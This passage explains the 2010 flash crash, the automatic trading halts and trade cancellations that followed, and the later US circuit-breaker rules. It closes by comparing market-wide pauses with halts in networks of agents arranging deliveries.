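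At 14:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

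Several kinds of automatic halt then took effect:

| Who halted | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) | All trading in these futures for five seconds, from 14:45:28 | The price steadied and began to recover |
| The New York Stock Exchange | Fast trading in some shares, on that exchange only | Trading continued on other exchanges |
| Individual trading firms | Their own programs | Many buyers disappeared |

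The firms' own pauses did the most visible damage. Staff needed time to check whether the prices were errors, whether their systems could handle the volume and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some firms came back with worse offers, and a significant number stayed out. One firm's withdrawal would hardly have mattered, but so many left at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Automatic sell orders then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

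It is less clear whether the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown helped. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives two opposing views: that the slowdown sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further, or that it gave buyers time to arrive. CME Group noted that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the New York exchange had slowed trading in them. But CME owned the futures exchange, so it had a reason to blame the stock market.

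Two other exchanges had already stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a sister exchange. The rules allowed this, calling it "self-help", when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to reply. Self-help is a sensible default when a partner stops replying, but some observers thought it cut off buyers when the market most needed them.

The five-second pause worked better, probably because it applied to everyone who traded those futures. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, but it was long enough for some programs to adjust and for new buy orders to arrive. CME Group credited the pause with the recovery. Prices might have recovered without it, and one event isn't enough to be sure, but the regulators' staff also concluded that pausing a whole market can help.

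After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled all trades that were at least 60% away from earlier prices. This was a large-scale compensating action, and it had side effects. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 each, just after they had been worth $40, and then sold them at $38. Cancelling only the purchase would leave the firm owing 1,000 shares it didn't have. Fear of this was one reason firms had stopped trading.

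### What market-wide limits changed

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall, but they did not trigger that day. The lowest threshold was a fall of 10%. The main indices were already down by more than 4% before they dropped another 5–6%, so a rough estimate of their level, as a share of the previous day's close, is

0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912

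or a fall of about 9%. According to the law firm Cooley, in Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, these breakers had triggered only once since 1988.

Under a rule that regulators introduced in June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes on all American markets if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC phased in a later system, which added price bands, from April 2013. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, it blocks trades more than 5% away from recent prices for the most heavily traded shares, and more than 10% away for most others. Trading can continue inside the band, much as agents could keep working within limits that their principals had agreed in advance.

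The market-wide thresholds are also lower now, at 7%, 13% and 20%, so a fall like the one in 2010 would probably cause a halt. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that reaching either of the first two thresholds stops trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and not after 15:25, so a false alarm at either causes only a short delay. Reaching the third ends trading for the day. The halts also cover trades made outside the exchanges, so traders can't avoid them by trading there.

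Even these trading halts needed fixes and regular testing. After the markets used them in March 2020, the options exchanges had to remove delays in how their systems responded to halt messages, according to a 2022 SEC order. Some trading firms now have to test at least once a year that they can receive a halt message and start trading again.

### Where networks of agents differ

The most important difference is that the markets have a regulator. The SEC could approve one set of trading halts for every exchange and later require the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records what happened. Nobody has that power over a manufacturer, a supplier and a carrier. An online marketplace can partly fill that role for its own users because it can hold back their agents' messages, but it has no control over deals they make elsewhere.

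Markets also have an obvious number to watch, since everyone can compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. No single figure shows that a delivery is going wrong. The bearings order failed because of two times that each looked ordinary and were recorded in different logs.

A pause does less harm in a market than in most joint tasks, because people keep the shares and money they already have while trading stops. When agents stop arranging a delivery, the truck is still due somewhere and the production line still needs its bearings by 06:00. A 15-minute halt at 11:05 on Thursday would have done no harm, and it might have saved the delivery if someone had used it to compare the two times. The same halt at 19:55, just before the truck's last possible departure, could by itself have stopped the line.
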